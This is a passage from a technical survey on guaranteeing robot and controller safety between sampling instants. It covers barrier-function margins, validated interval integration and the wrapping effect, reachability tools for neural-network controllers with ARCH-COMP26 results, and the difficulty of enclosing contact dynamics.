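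*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (Daş, Welch and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to uncertain systems and requires the reserve to cover the largest possible gap between the predicted value of $s$ at the end of the period and the lowest value on the actual path. Every value during the period is then at least $s(x_k) - \alpha(s(x_k))$, which isn't negative as long as $\alpha(s) \le s$. The paper's proof covers only the sampling instants, but the same inequality holds throughout the period.

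Taking the largest gap over all inputs can make this reserve excessive. Suppose the cart is 10 mm from the wall but moving away from it at 0.5 m/s, and its acceleration can be up to 5 m/s² in either direction. Within 0.2 s it could move 0.2 m farther away, so $\delta$ must be 0.2 m. Even with the most permissive choice, $\alpha(s) = s$, the cart then has to finish at least 0.2 m from the wall. Although it is already moving away, it must accelerate away at 4.5 m/s² or more, which is close to its limit.

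The crane controller reduces this caution by estimating $\delta$ as it runs. It draws possible states around the measured one, simulates each with the previous input, and compares $s$ at a grid of times within the period. This checks more times but gives up the continuous guarantee, so it can still miss a dip between grid points. Applying the elementary bound to the grid spacing would account for such dips. The published rule for choosing $\delta$ also seems to contain a sign error. The definition limits $\delta$ from below, but the rule minimizes $\delta$ while limiting it from above, which would give zero whenever zero is allowed.

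Daş and colleagues tested the controller on a model crane that lowered a pipe 4 cm wide into a tube with a 5 cm opening. A moving platform swung the crane's base 5 cm to each side once per second, to imitate a ship at sea. The payload violated the safety limit with the plain constraint $s \ge 0$ but stayed safe with the reserve, both in simulation and on the hardware.

These tests are weak evidence about violations between samples, because the same reserve also covered errors in the model and the sensors. In the simulation, the payload's position could be off by 3 cm along each axis. The platform's peak acceleration was about 2 m/s², and the controller planned one second ahead in 30 intervals. Over one interval, the elementary bound for the platform's motion is 0.3 mm, so the reserve probably helped mostly by covering the other errors.

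### Sampling-aware barrier functions

Motors change a robot's acceleration, not its velocity, so $\dot{s}$ usually doesn't contain the input when $s$ is a distance. High-order barrier functions handle this by defining a second function, such as

$$\psi = \dot{s} + \lambda s.$$

If $\psi$ stays non-negative, so does $s$. The input appears in $\dot{\psi}$. With $\lambda$ = 2 per second, the robot may approach an obstacle 10 mm away at no more than 20 mm/s.

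In November 2025, Liu, Xiao and Belta, in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, added a margin to this construction. In its simplest form, their condition is

$$\dot{\psi}(t_k) \ge -\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{T}\,\psi(t_k) + \frac{M_kT}{2},$$

where $M_k$ bounds the second derivative of $\psi$ during the current period. This is Breeden and colleagues' last condition with $\gamma = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$, applied to $\psi$ instead of $s$. It also allows constraints that change over time, such as a target region the robot must reach by a deadline.

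The condition can leave the controller with no valid input, so Liu, Xiao and Belta also tested a relaxed version. It multiplies $e^{-\lambda T}$ by a number between 0 and 1, which the controller lowers when it would otherwise have no solution. Lowering this number has the same effect as raising $\gamma$ toward 1. The guarantee still holds because $\psi$ still can't become negative. With their settings, $\lambda$ = 2 per second and $T$ = 0.1 s, $\gamma$ is normally 0.18, so full relaxation makes the closed-off zone about 5.5 times thinner.

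Their test was a simulated vehicle that started 3 units from the center of a round obstacle with a radius of 1. It had to reach a region on the far side within 5 seconds. The results depended on how directly it faced the obstacle at the start:

| Starting direction | High-order function, no margin | Sampling-aware | Sampling-aware, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (straight at the obstacle) | Entered the obstacle | No valid input | Reached the target |
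| 15° | Entered the obstacle | No valid input | Reached the target |
| 30° and 90° | Did not enter | No valid input | Reached the target |

The safety condition was too strict at 0° and 15°, and the deadline was too strict at the two larger angles. The relaxed version also completed a 22-second course with three obstacles and three target regions. Liu, Xiao and Belta describe the unrelaxed version as safe when it found no valid input, but a real vehicle would have kept moving and needed a backup controller.

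The method's weak point is $M_k$. The proof requires $M_k$ to be a true upper bound, but the controller estimates it by evaluating a formula at three to five instants within the period and taking the largest value. The paper gives a correction for larger values that may occur between those instants, but the correction requires another Lipschitz constant. Without it, the margin is only an estimate.

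### Several agents and an adversary

Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, extends the Lipschitz approach to groups of robots, some of which may try to cause a collision. The safety function is a symmetric matrix $H$, and a state is safe if none of the matrix's eigenvalues is negative. One matrix can combine several constraints. The robots must keep every eigenvalue of $\dot{H} + cH$ at or above

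$$\delta = T\,(L_F + b_uL_G + cL_H)(b_F + b_ub_G).$$

The first bracket contains Lipschitz constants for the matrix and its rate of change. The second bracket bounds how fast the combined state of all the robots can change, and $b_u$ is the largest combined input.

An adversary always chooses the input that reduces $H$ the most, and the cooperating robots have to compensate. The margin stays the same because it already allows for every possible input. This definition of an adversary is ambiguous unless $H$ is a single number, because matrices can't always be ranked. One input may reduce one eigenvalue the most, while another input reduces a different eigenvalue the most.

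Usevitch reports no experiment, and the margin is likely to be large. Like the linear Lipschitz margin, it shrinks only in proportion to $T$. The bound on the combined speed also grows with the square root of the number of robots. If the constants for $H$ stay the same, a group of 100 identical robots therefore needs at least ten times the margin of one robot, even when only two of the 100 are close together.

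### Planning a path that is safe throughout

A trajectory planner's waypoints, or nodes, are further apart in time. With nodes 0.5 s apart and $M$ = 5 m/s², the elementary bound allows a violation of 16 cm between them. Collision tests along the path can catch contact with an obstacle, but other constraints, such as a limit on speed or tilt, need a different method.

Purnanand Elango and colleagues proposed one in 2024 that adds up the violation over time. Write the constraint as $g \le 0$, and let an extra variable $y$ grow whenever the path violates it:

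$$\dot{y} = \max(0, g)^2.$$

The optimizer then limits the growth of $y$ between successive nodes to a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the growth is zero, the path satisfies the constraint at every instant. The tolerance can't be zero, because standard optimizers rely on the gradient of the violation, which vanishes on every path that satisfies the constraint.

Suppose a vehicle drives at 2 m/s toward a post with a radius of 0.3 m, and the nodes are 0.5 s apart. A straight path through the post can have one node 0.5 m before the post's center and the next 0.5 m after it. If the constraints apply only at the nodes, the optimizer keeps this path. In the integrated constraint, let $g$ be the depth inside the post. The path spends 0.3 s inside, which increases $y$ by 0.009 m²·s, so the optimizer must choose a path around the post.

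A small tolerance can still hide a noticeable violation. If $g$ changes at a rate of at most $L_g$, a violation of depth $d$ makes $y$ grow by at least $d^3/(3L_g)$, so

$$d \le (3L_g\varepsilon)^{1/3}.$$

At 2 m/s, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows a depth of up to 18 mm. Limiting the depth to 1 mm requires a tolerance of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Alternatively, the planner can keep the looser tolerance and enlarge the post by 18 mm. With constraints only at the nodes, the same 1 mm limit would require roughly 20 times as many nodes, because the distance from the post has a second derivative of about 13 m/s² when the vehicle skims past it.

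The integral doesn't remove sampling completely. A numerical integrator calculates $y$ from values of $g$ at separate instants, so it can miss a wire that the vehicle crosses between two of them.

### Missing constants and missing inputs

Every method that covers the whole interval needs a bound on how fast some quantity changes, and contact makes such bounds very large. The earlier 1 kg body that hit a contact spring at 1 m/s had a peak acceleration of 316 m/s². With samples 20 ms apart, the elementary bound for that acceleration is 16 mm, five times as deep as the body actually sank. For rigid contact, no finite $M$ exists. Lipschitz margins are even worse. The foot with regularized friction had a Lipschitz constant of about 49,000 per second, so over 20 ms the exponential in the oldest margin would be about 10⁴²⁵.

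Neural models have a related problem. A simple bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of each layer's largest amplification. Four layers that each amplify a change by up to five times give a bound of 625, although the whole network may never amplify a change by nearly that much. The loose bound matters only if the network models the machine. A neural policy needs no Lipschitz constant, because its output stays constant between samples and the motor limits bound it. Usevitch likewise notes that the control law doesn't have to be continuous.

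An overestimated constant can make the margin so large that no input satisfies the condition. Breeden and colleagues show how to rule this out in advance. Suppose that in every safe state some input achieves $\dot{s} \ge -\Gamma s + m$, where $m$ is positive. At the boundary, this means the robot can move away at a speed of at least $m$. Their second-derivative condition then always has a valid input if

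$$T \le \min\left(\frac{\gamma}{\Gamma}, \frac{2m}{M}\right).$$

With $M$ = 5 m/s² and $m$ = 0.05 m/s, the second limit is 20 ms. If $M$ is really 50 m/s², it drops to 2 ms. Shorter periods shrink the margins, but Taylor and colleagues warn that very high rates may be impractical and can excite dynamics that the model leaves out.

Another option is to accept a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a system can stay inside a slightly enlarged safe set if the error from holding the input is small enough. This is reasonable when the boundary already includes a margin of a few centimeters, as a zone around a person should, but less useful for a pipe with 5 mm of clearance on each side.

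The bounds are most useful for motion without contact. An arm on a fixed base has a modest $M$ while it moves through free space, but on a walking robot every footfall can shake the arm, so $M$ has to include those shocks. An engineer who can only estimate $M$ from tests should treat it as an assumption and monitor the real acceleration with a fast accelerometer. If a reading exceeds the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and the arm may already have crossed the boundary.

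## Enclosing the true trajectory with validated integration

A margin such as $MT^2/8$ depends on a constant that an engineer has to know in advance. Validated integration computes its own bounds at every step, and only for the region the motion can reach during that step. It produces an enclosure, a set that provably contains every exact solution from the given starting states. The enclosure accounts for all of the error, including the computer's rounding, while CENIC's step doubling only gives an estimate.

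### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers:

$$[a,b] + [c,d] = [a+c,\ b+d], \qquad [a,b] - [c,d] = [a-d,\ b-c].$$

The product of two intervals ranges from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. To allow for rounding error, the program rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up, which is called outward rounding. With four decimal digits, one third becomes [0.3333, 0.3334].

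The resulting ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives the example of $x/(1+x)$ for $x$ between 1 and 2, where the true values lie between 1/2 and 2/3. Interval arithmetic divides [1, 2] by [2, 3] and returns [1/3, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as if they could take different values. Specialists call this the dependency problem. Writing the same function as $1 - 1/(1+x)$, where $x$ occurs only once, gives the exact range.

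### A validated step

Ramon Moore developed the basic two-stage method in the 1960s. The first stage finds a box that contains the motion during the whole step. The second uses that box to compute a much tighter set that contains the state at the end of the step. Zhang and Yap observe in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025) that all validated integrators still seem to follow this pattern.

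Take the equation $\dot{x} = -x$, with a starting value anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and a step of 0.1. For the first stage, guess the box $F$ = [0.75, 1.15] and apply the inclusion test

$$X_0 + [0,h]\,f(F) \subseteq F,$$

where $X_0$ is the starting interval and $f$ the rate of change. Inside $F$ the rate lies in [−1.15, −0.75], so the left side is

$$[0.9,\ 1.1] + [0,\ 0.1]\cdot[-1.15,\ -0.75] = [0.785,\ 1.1].$$

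This lies inside $F$, so the box passes. A solution would have to reach 0.75 or 1.15 before leaving $F$. Until then, its rate stays within the computed range, so it can't fall below 0.785 or rise above 1.1 during the step. It therefore stays inside $F$ for the whole step.

Passing the test also proves that a solution exists for the whole step. Explicit Euler stepped past the time when the solution of $\dot{x} = x^2$ becomes infinite, but an integrator that uses the inclusion test can't. From a value $x$, the solution becomes infinite after time $1/x$, and the test accepts only steps up to $1/(4x)$, so each step covers at most a quarter of the remaining time.

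The second stage uses a Taylor expansion with an exact remainder:

$$x(h) = x_0 + h f(x_0) + \frac{h^2}{2}\,\ddot{x}(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is an unknown instant during the step. Here $\ddot{x} = x$, and $F$ contains $x$ at every instant, so the remainder lies in 0.005 × [0.75, 1.15] = [0.00375, 0.00575]. The other two terms add up to $0.9x_0$, which lies in [0.81, 0.99]. The result is

$$x(0.1) \in [0.81375,\ 0.99575].$$

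The exact range is [0.81435, 0.99532], so the enclosure is too wide by only about 0.001 in total.

That accuracy depends on combining the terms $x_0 - 0.1x_0$ into $0.9x_0$ first. A program that evaluates them separately gets

$$[0.9,\ 1.1] - [0.09,\ 0.11] = [0.79,\ 1.01],$$

and the remainder turns this into [0.79375, 1.01575]. That interval is wider than the one it started from, although all the solutions are moving closer together. After ten such steps it would be more than 0.5 wide, compared with an exact width of 0.074. Neher and colleagues point out that enclosures in Moore's original method widen at every step.

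The usual remedy is to follow the midpoint and the deviation from it separately. The midpoint moves from 1 to 0.9, and the deviation of ±0.1 shrinks by the factor 0.9 to ±0.09, which gives [0.81, 0.99] again. Zhang and Yap also use the logarithmic norm $\mu$, a number that limits how fast two solutions can separate:

$$\|x_1(t) - x_2(t)\| \le \|x_1(0) - x_2(0)\|\,e^{\mu t}.$$

The logarithmic norm $\mu$ can be negative, unlike $L$ in the earlier error bound, and here it is $-1$. For an undamped spring in suitably scaled units, $\mu = 0$, so this bound doesn't grow with time.

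Zhang and Yap prove that their integrator always finishes, provided that every starting state has a unique solution. The integrator may shrink the starting set to reach the requested accuracy. As far as they know, earlier validated integrators guaranteed only that any answer they returned was correct.

### The wrapping effect

With two or more variables, a box can also grow because its shape doesn't match the set of solutions it encloses, which is called the wrapping effect. Neher and colleagues rotate a square by 45 degrees and enclose it in an upright box, which has twice the square's area. The next step has to start from the whole box, including corners that no solution from the original square can reach.

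The mass on a spring shows how serious it can be. In scaled units, its position and velocity trace a circle, so a set of starting states simply rotates and returns to its original place after one cycle. Enclosing the set in an upright box at every step multiplies its width each time by

$$\cos(h\omega) + \sin(h\omega).$$

With $\omega$ = 10 radians per second and a 10 ms step, the width grows about 300-fold in one cycle, so an uncertainty of 1 mm becomes 30 cm in 0.63 s. A smaller step makes an ordinary simulation of the spring more accurate, but it makes this enclosure wider. Halving the step raises the growth to about 400-fold per cycle, and as the step shrinks further, the growth approaches $e^{2\pi}$, or 535-fold.

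Rudolf Lohner's remedy is to store the box in coordinates that turn with the motion. For the spring, the rotating box fits the set, so only the remainders widen the box. If the motion also stretches the set, the coordinate axes can become nearly parallel, and converting between coordinate systems then causes large errors. The most common version therefore uses a QR decomposition to choose perpendicular axes at every step, as *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2022) explains.

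Zonotopes allow more shapes than a box. A zonotope consists of a center $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, called generators:

$$\Big\{\,c + \sum_i \xi_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1\,\Big\}.$$

A linear map, such as a rotation, applies to the center and each generator separately, so it causes no wrapping. The remainder of each step adds new generators to the list, so tools eventually replace the shortest generators with a small box, which brings back a little wrapping.

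Taylor models keep a formula that links the current state to the starting state. In the example, write the starting value as $1 + 0.1s$ with $s$ between −1 and 1. After the step, the Taylor model is

$$0.9 + 0.09s + [0.00375,\ 0.00575].$$

The program subtracts the polynomials symbolically, which avoids the unnecessary widening. Polynomials of higher degree can also describe curved sets, so Taylor models are better suited to nonlinear equations and large starting sets. However, Taylor models need a lot of memory. A polynomial of degree three in 12 variables has 455 coefficients, and each of the 12 state variables needs its own polynomial.

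### Tucker's proof about the Lorenz attractor

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied three equations derived from a simplified model of convection:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

Simulated solutions stayed in a bounded region but separated from each other exponentially. Lorenz conjectured that the equations have a strange attractor, a set that draws in nearby solutions while the motion on it is chaotic. No simulation could settle this, because numerical error soon puts any computed solution far from the exact one. The mathematician Stephen Smale later put the question on his list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century.

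*A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) proved the conjecture with interval arithmetic and outward rounding. The algorithm divides the starting region into small pieces and encloses the motion of each piece. No enclosure has to last long, because solutions keep crossing the same surface. If every piece of a region on that surface returns to the region, the same result applies to every later return. Combined with bounds on how the motion stretches the pieces, this result lets a finite computation prove chaos over unlimited time.

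The Lorenz example shows that chaos doesn't rule out proving where a system's motion stays, which is useful to someone checking a robot. But the Lorenz system has only three smooth equations and no collisions.

### Reachability tools

A reachability tool repeats the validated step to enclose every state that a system can reach from a starting set. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, the tool checks the sets that cover each whole step, as well as those at the end of each step. The ball flying at a thin wall can't tunnel through it undetected, because the enclosure contains the ball's whole exact path, not just a path drawn between two computed states.

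An overlap with the unsafe region doesn't prove a violation, because the enclosure may be too wide. Suppose the claim in the one-variable example is that $x$ stays above 0.8 during the step. The first-stage result, [0.785, 1.1], can't prove this. Keeping time as a variable in the Taylor model gives, for every $t$ up to 0.1,

$$x(t) \ge 0.9(1 - t) + 0.375t^2 \ge 0.81375,$$

which proves the claim at every instant.

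With a neural controller, a tool repeats the following cycle once per control period:

1. Enclose the state at the sampling instant.
2. Pass that set through the network to enclose every command it might give.
3. Hold each command constant, as the zero-order hold does, and enclose the motion until the next sample.

The second task requires bounds for each neuron. A common type of neuron outputs $\max(0,z)$. If its input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between $0.75z$ and $0.75z + 0.75$. These bounds preserve how the output depends on the input, which the interval [0, 3] would lose.

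That link matters because feedback works by matching the command to the state. Suppose a controller reads a position $x$ in [0.9, 1.1], sets the velocity to $-x$ and holds it for 0.1 s. The position afterward lies in [0.81, 0.99]. If the tool doesn't track which command belongs to which position, it gets [0.79, 1.01], the same result as the careless evaluation earlier. The computed set would then grow at every decision, even though the controller is shrinking the true set.

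Current tools keep the link in different ways. CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, whose points depend on the factors $\xi_i$ and their products. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the machine and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Flow*, an older tool based on Taylor models.

### The 2026 competition

An annual competition compares these tools on shared problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results for neural-network controllers. Four tools tried 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table gives the computing time for each proof by the three tools that model the hold, on a selection of the benchmarks:

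| System | States | Control period | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.05 s | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 0.1 s | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 0.05 s | 1 s | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 0.2 s | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
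| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.02 s | 10 s | Not proved | Not proved | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

No tool proved the last two from the full set of starting states. CORA proved the cart-pole in 227 s after cutting the starting range of each of the four variables to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the short control period caused the difficulty. The run contains 500 decisions, and if each one widened the set by 1%, it would grow 145-fold. The pole must also end within 0.001 radians of upright, from a starting range of ±0.1.

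For the docking problem, Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear safety limit, which lets the spacecraft go faster when it is farther from its target. The starting set also leaves almost no margin. Its top speed is 0.396, and the limit at its closest corner is 0.403, so even a slight overestimate breaks the limit. JuliaReach proved the property in 7.5 s once the range of starting velocities was halved.

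A set that is too large for one enclosure can be split into smaller sets. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, which helps explain why it took almost an hour. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Splitting becomes impractical with many variables, because halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces.

Training a controller on sets of states instead of single states can make the proof easier. CORA verified such a controller for the navigation benchmark in 2.3 s, about 180 times faster than it verified the benchmark's standard controller.

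The tools also proved that some controllers fail. CORA and JuliaReach enclosed a single run of the 12-state airplane and showed that it leaves the safe region. If a smooth simulation appears to break a limit, enclosing that run can show that the violation isn't numerical error. Enclosing a run from a single starting state is also much easier than enclosing all the runs from a large set of states.

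The fourth tool, immrax, solved a different problem, because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller reaches its target range in time and stays there, but immrax found a starting state from which the same controller arrives too late. The result depends on whether the command is held between updates, so a proof that leaves out the hold doesn't apply to the sampled controller. The competition's rules for discrete-time versions of the benchmarks raise a similar problem, because they replace the continuous equations with explicit Euler.

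These systems are still small compared with walking robots. The largest has 12 states, and no network has more than about a thousand neurons. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Why contact is hard to enclose

None of the machines in these benchmarks makes or breaks contact. Contact is difficult because trajectories from a set of starting states hit an obstacle at different times.

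Suppose a ball falls from a height between 0.99 and 1.01 m and keeps 80% of its speed when it bounces. The first possible impact comes after 449 ms and the last after 454 ms. Between these times, some of the possible balls are still falling at up to 4.45 m/s while others are already rising at up to 3.56 m/s. A single box must contain every velocity in between, including zero, although no ball is at rest. If the tool keeps this box for another 10 ms, the range of positions grows by 80 mm.

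The alternative is to follow the falling and rising balls as separate sets, then continue with one set once all the balls have bounced. This works for the first bounces, but the flights get shorter while the uncertainty about the time of each impact grows. By the 15th bounce, the earliest ball reaches its next impact before the latest ball has completed the current one, so the tool must follow several sets at once. The number of sets grows without limit near the Zeno time.

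A four-footed robot has the same problem at every step. If its feet land at nearly the same time, they could land in any of 24 orders, and each foot may stick or slide. Sets that only partly touch an obstacle are also difficult, because some solutions hit its edge and others miss it.

Compliant contact removes the jumps in velocity, but its stiffness limits the step size. Neher and colleagues point out that finding the first-stage box by simple iteration restricts the integrator to steps like those of explicit Euler, however accurate the second stage is. For the earlier damper of 10,000 N·s/m acting on a 1 kg body, the inclusion test requires a step below 0.1 ms. Higher-order tests can allow longer steps. In *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods*, Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot develop enclosures based on implicit methods, whose stability suits stiff equations. But the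 remainder in a Taylor or Runge–Kutta method also depends on derivatives, which jump when a contact spring switches on.

Platzer's bouncing ball, the verified contact problem described earlier, has two states and one contact, and its proof uses logic instead of enclosures. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has 36 states and 81 combinations of contacts. A six-joint arm has 12 states, as many as the quadrotor, so enclosing its motion through free space is much more realistic than enclosing the four-legged robot's walk.

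### Verified integrators

An enclosure can be wrong if the program that computes it has a mistake, and such mistakes are easy to make. Neher and colleagues give an example using a Taylor model of $e^x$ that is valid only for $x$ up to about 0.69. Substituting a model of $\cos x$, which reaches 1, gives the interval [2.339, 2.662] at $x = 0$. This interval excludes the true value, 2.718, even though every arithmetic operation was correct. Published theory can contain mistakes too. The original theorem behind shrink wrapping, a technique for reducing the wrapping effect in Taylor models, had a flaw that later work corrected.

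One response is to make the program easier for people to check. Nedialkov's *VNODE-LP* presents a validated integrator written entirely with literate programming, which combines the code and its explanation in a single document.

Machine-checked proofs give stronger assurance that an enclosure is correct. Immler's *A Verified Enclosure for the Lorenz Attractor* points out that Tucker's proof relied on a computation that nobody had formally verified. *Formally Verified Computation of Enclosures of Solutions of Ordinary Differential Equations* (Immler, 2016) describes an integrator written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker, which was used to check the proof that the computed sets contain the solutions. The integrator combines Runge–Kutta steps with affine arithmetic, which represents sets as zonotopes. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) then uses a verified solver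 to certify Tucker's computations.

The competition has a lower standard of evidence. Its organizers run each tool in a fixed software environment and publish the code, so others can repeat the results, but repeating a run would also repeat any bug. Agreement between independently written tools is better evidence, and none of CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved a property that another disproved. The report is inconsistent about immrax's attitude-control result, which is listed as a violation in the table but described as verified in the text.

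When someone's safety depends on a claim, an engineer can confirm the result with a second tool and check that both tools round outward. A verified integrator gives stronger assurance for the motion between decisions, but the bounds on the neural network need a separate proof.
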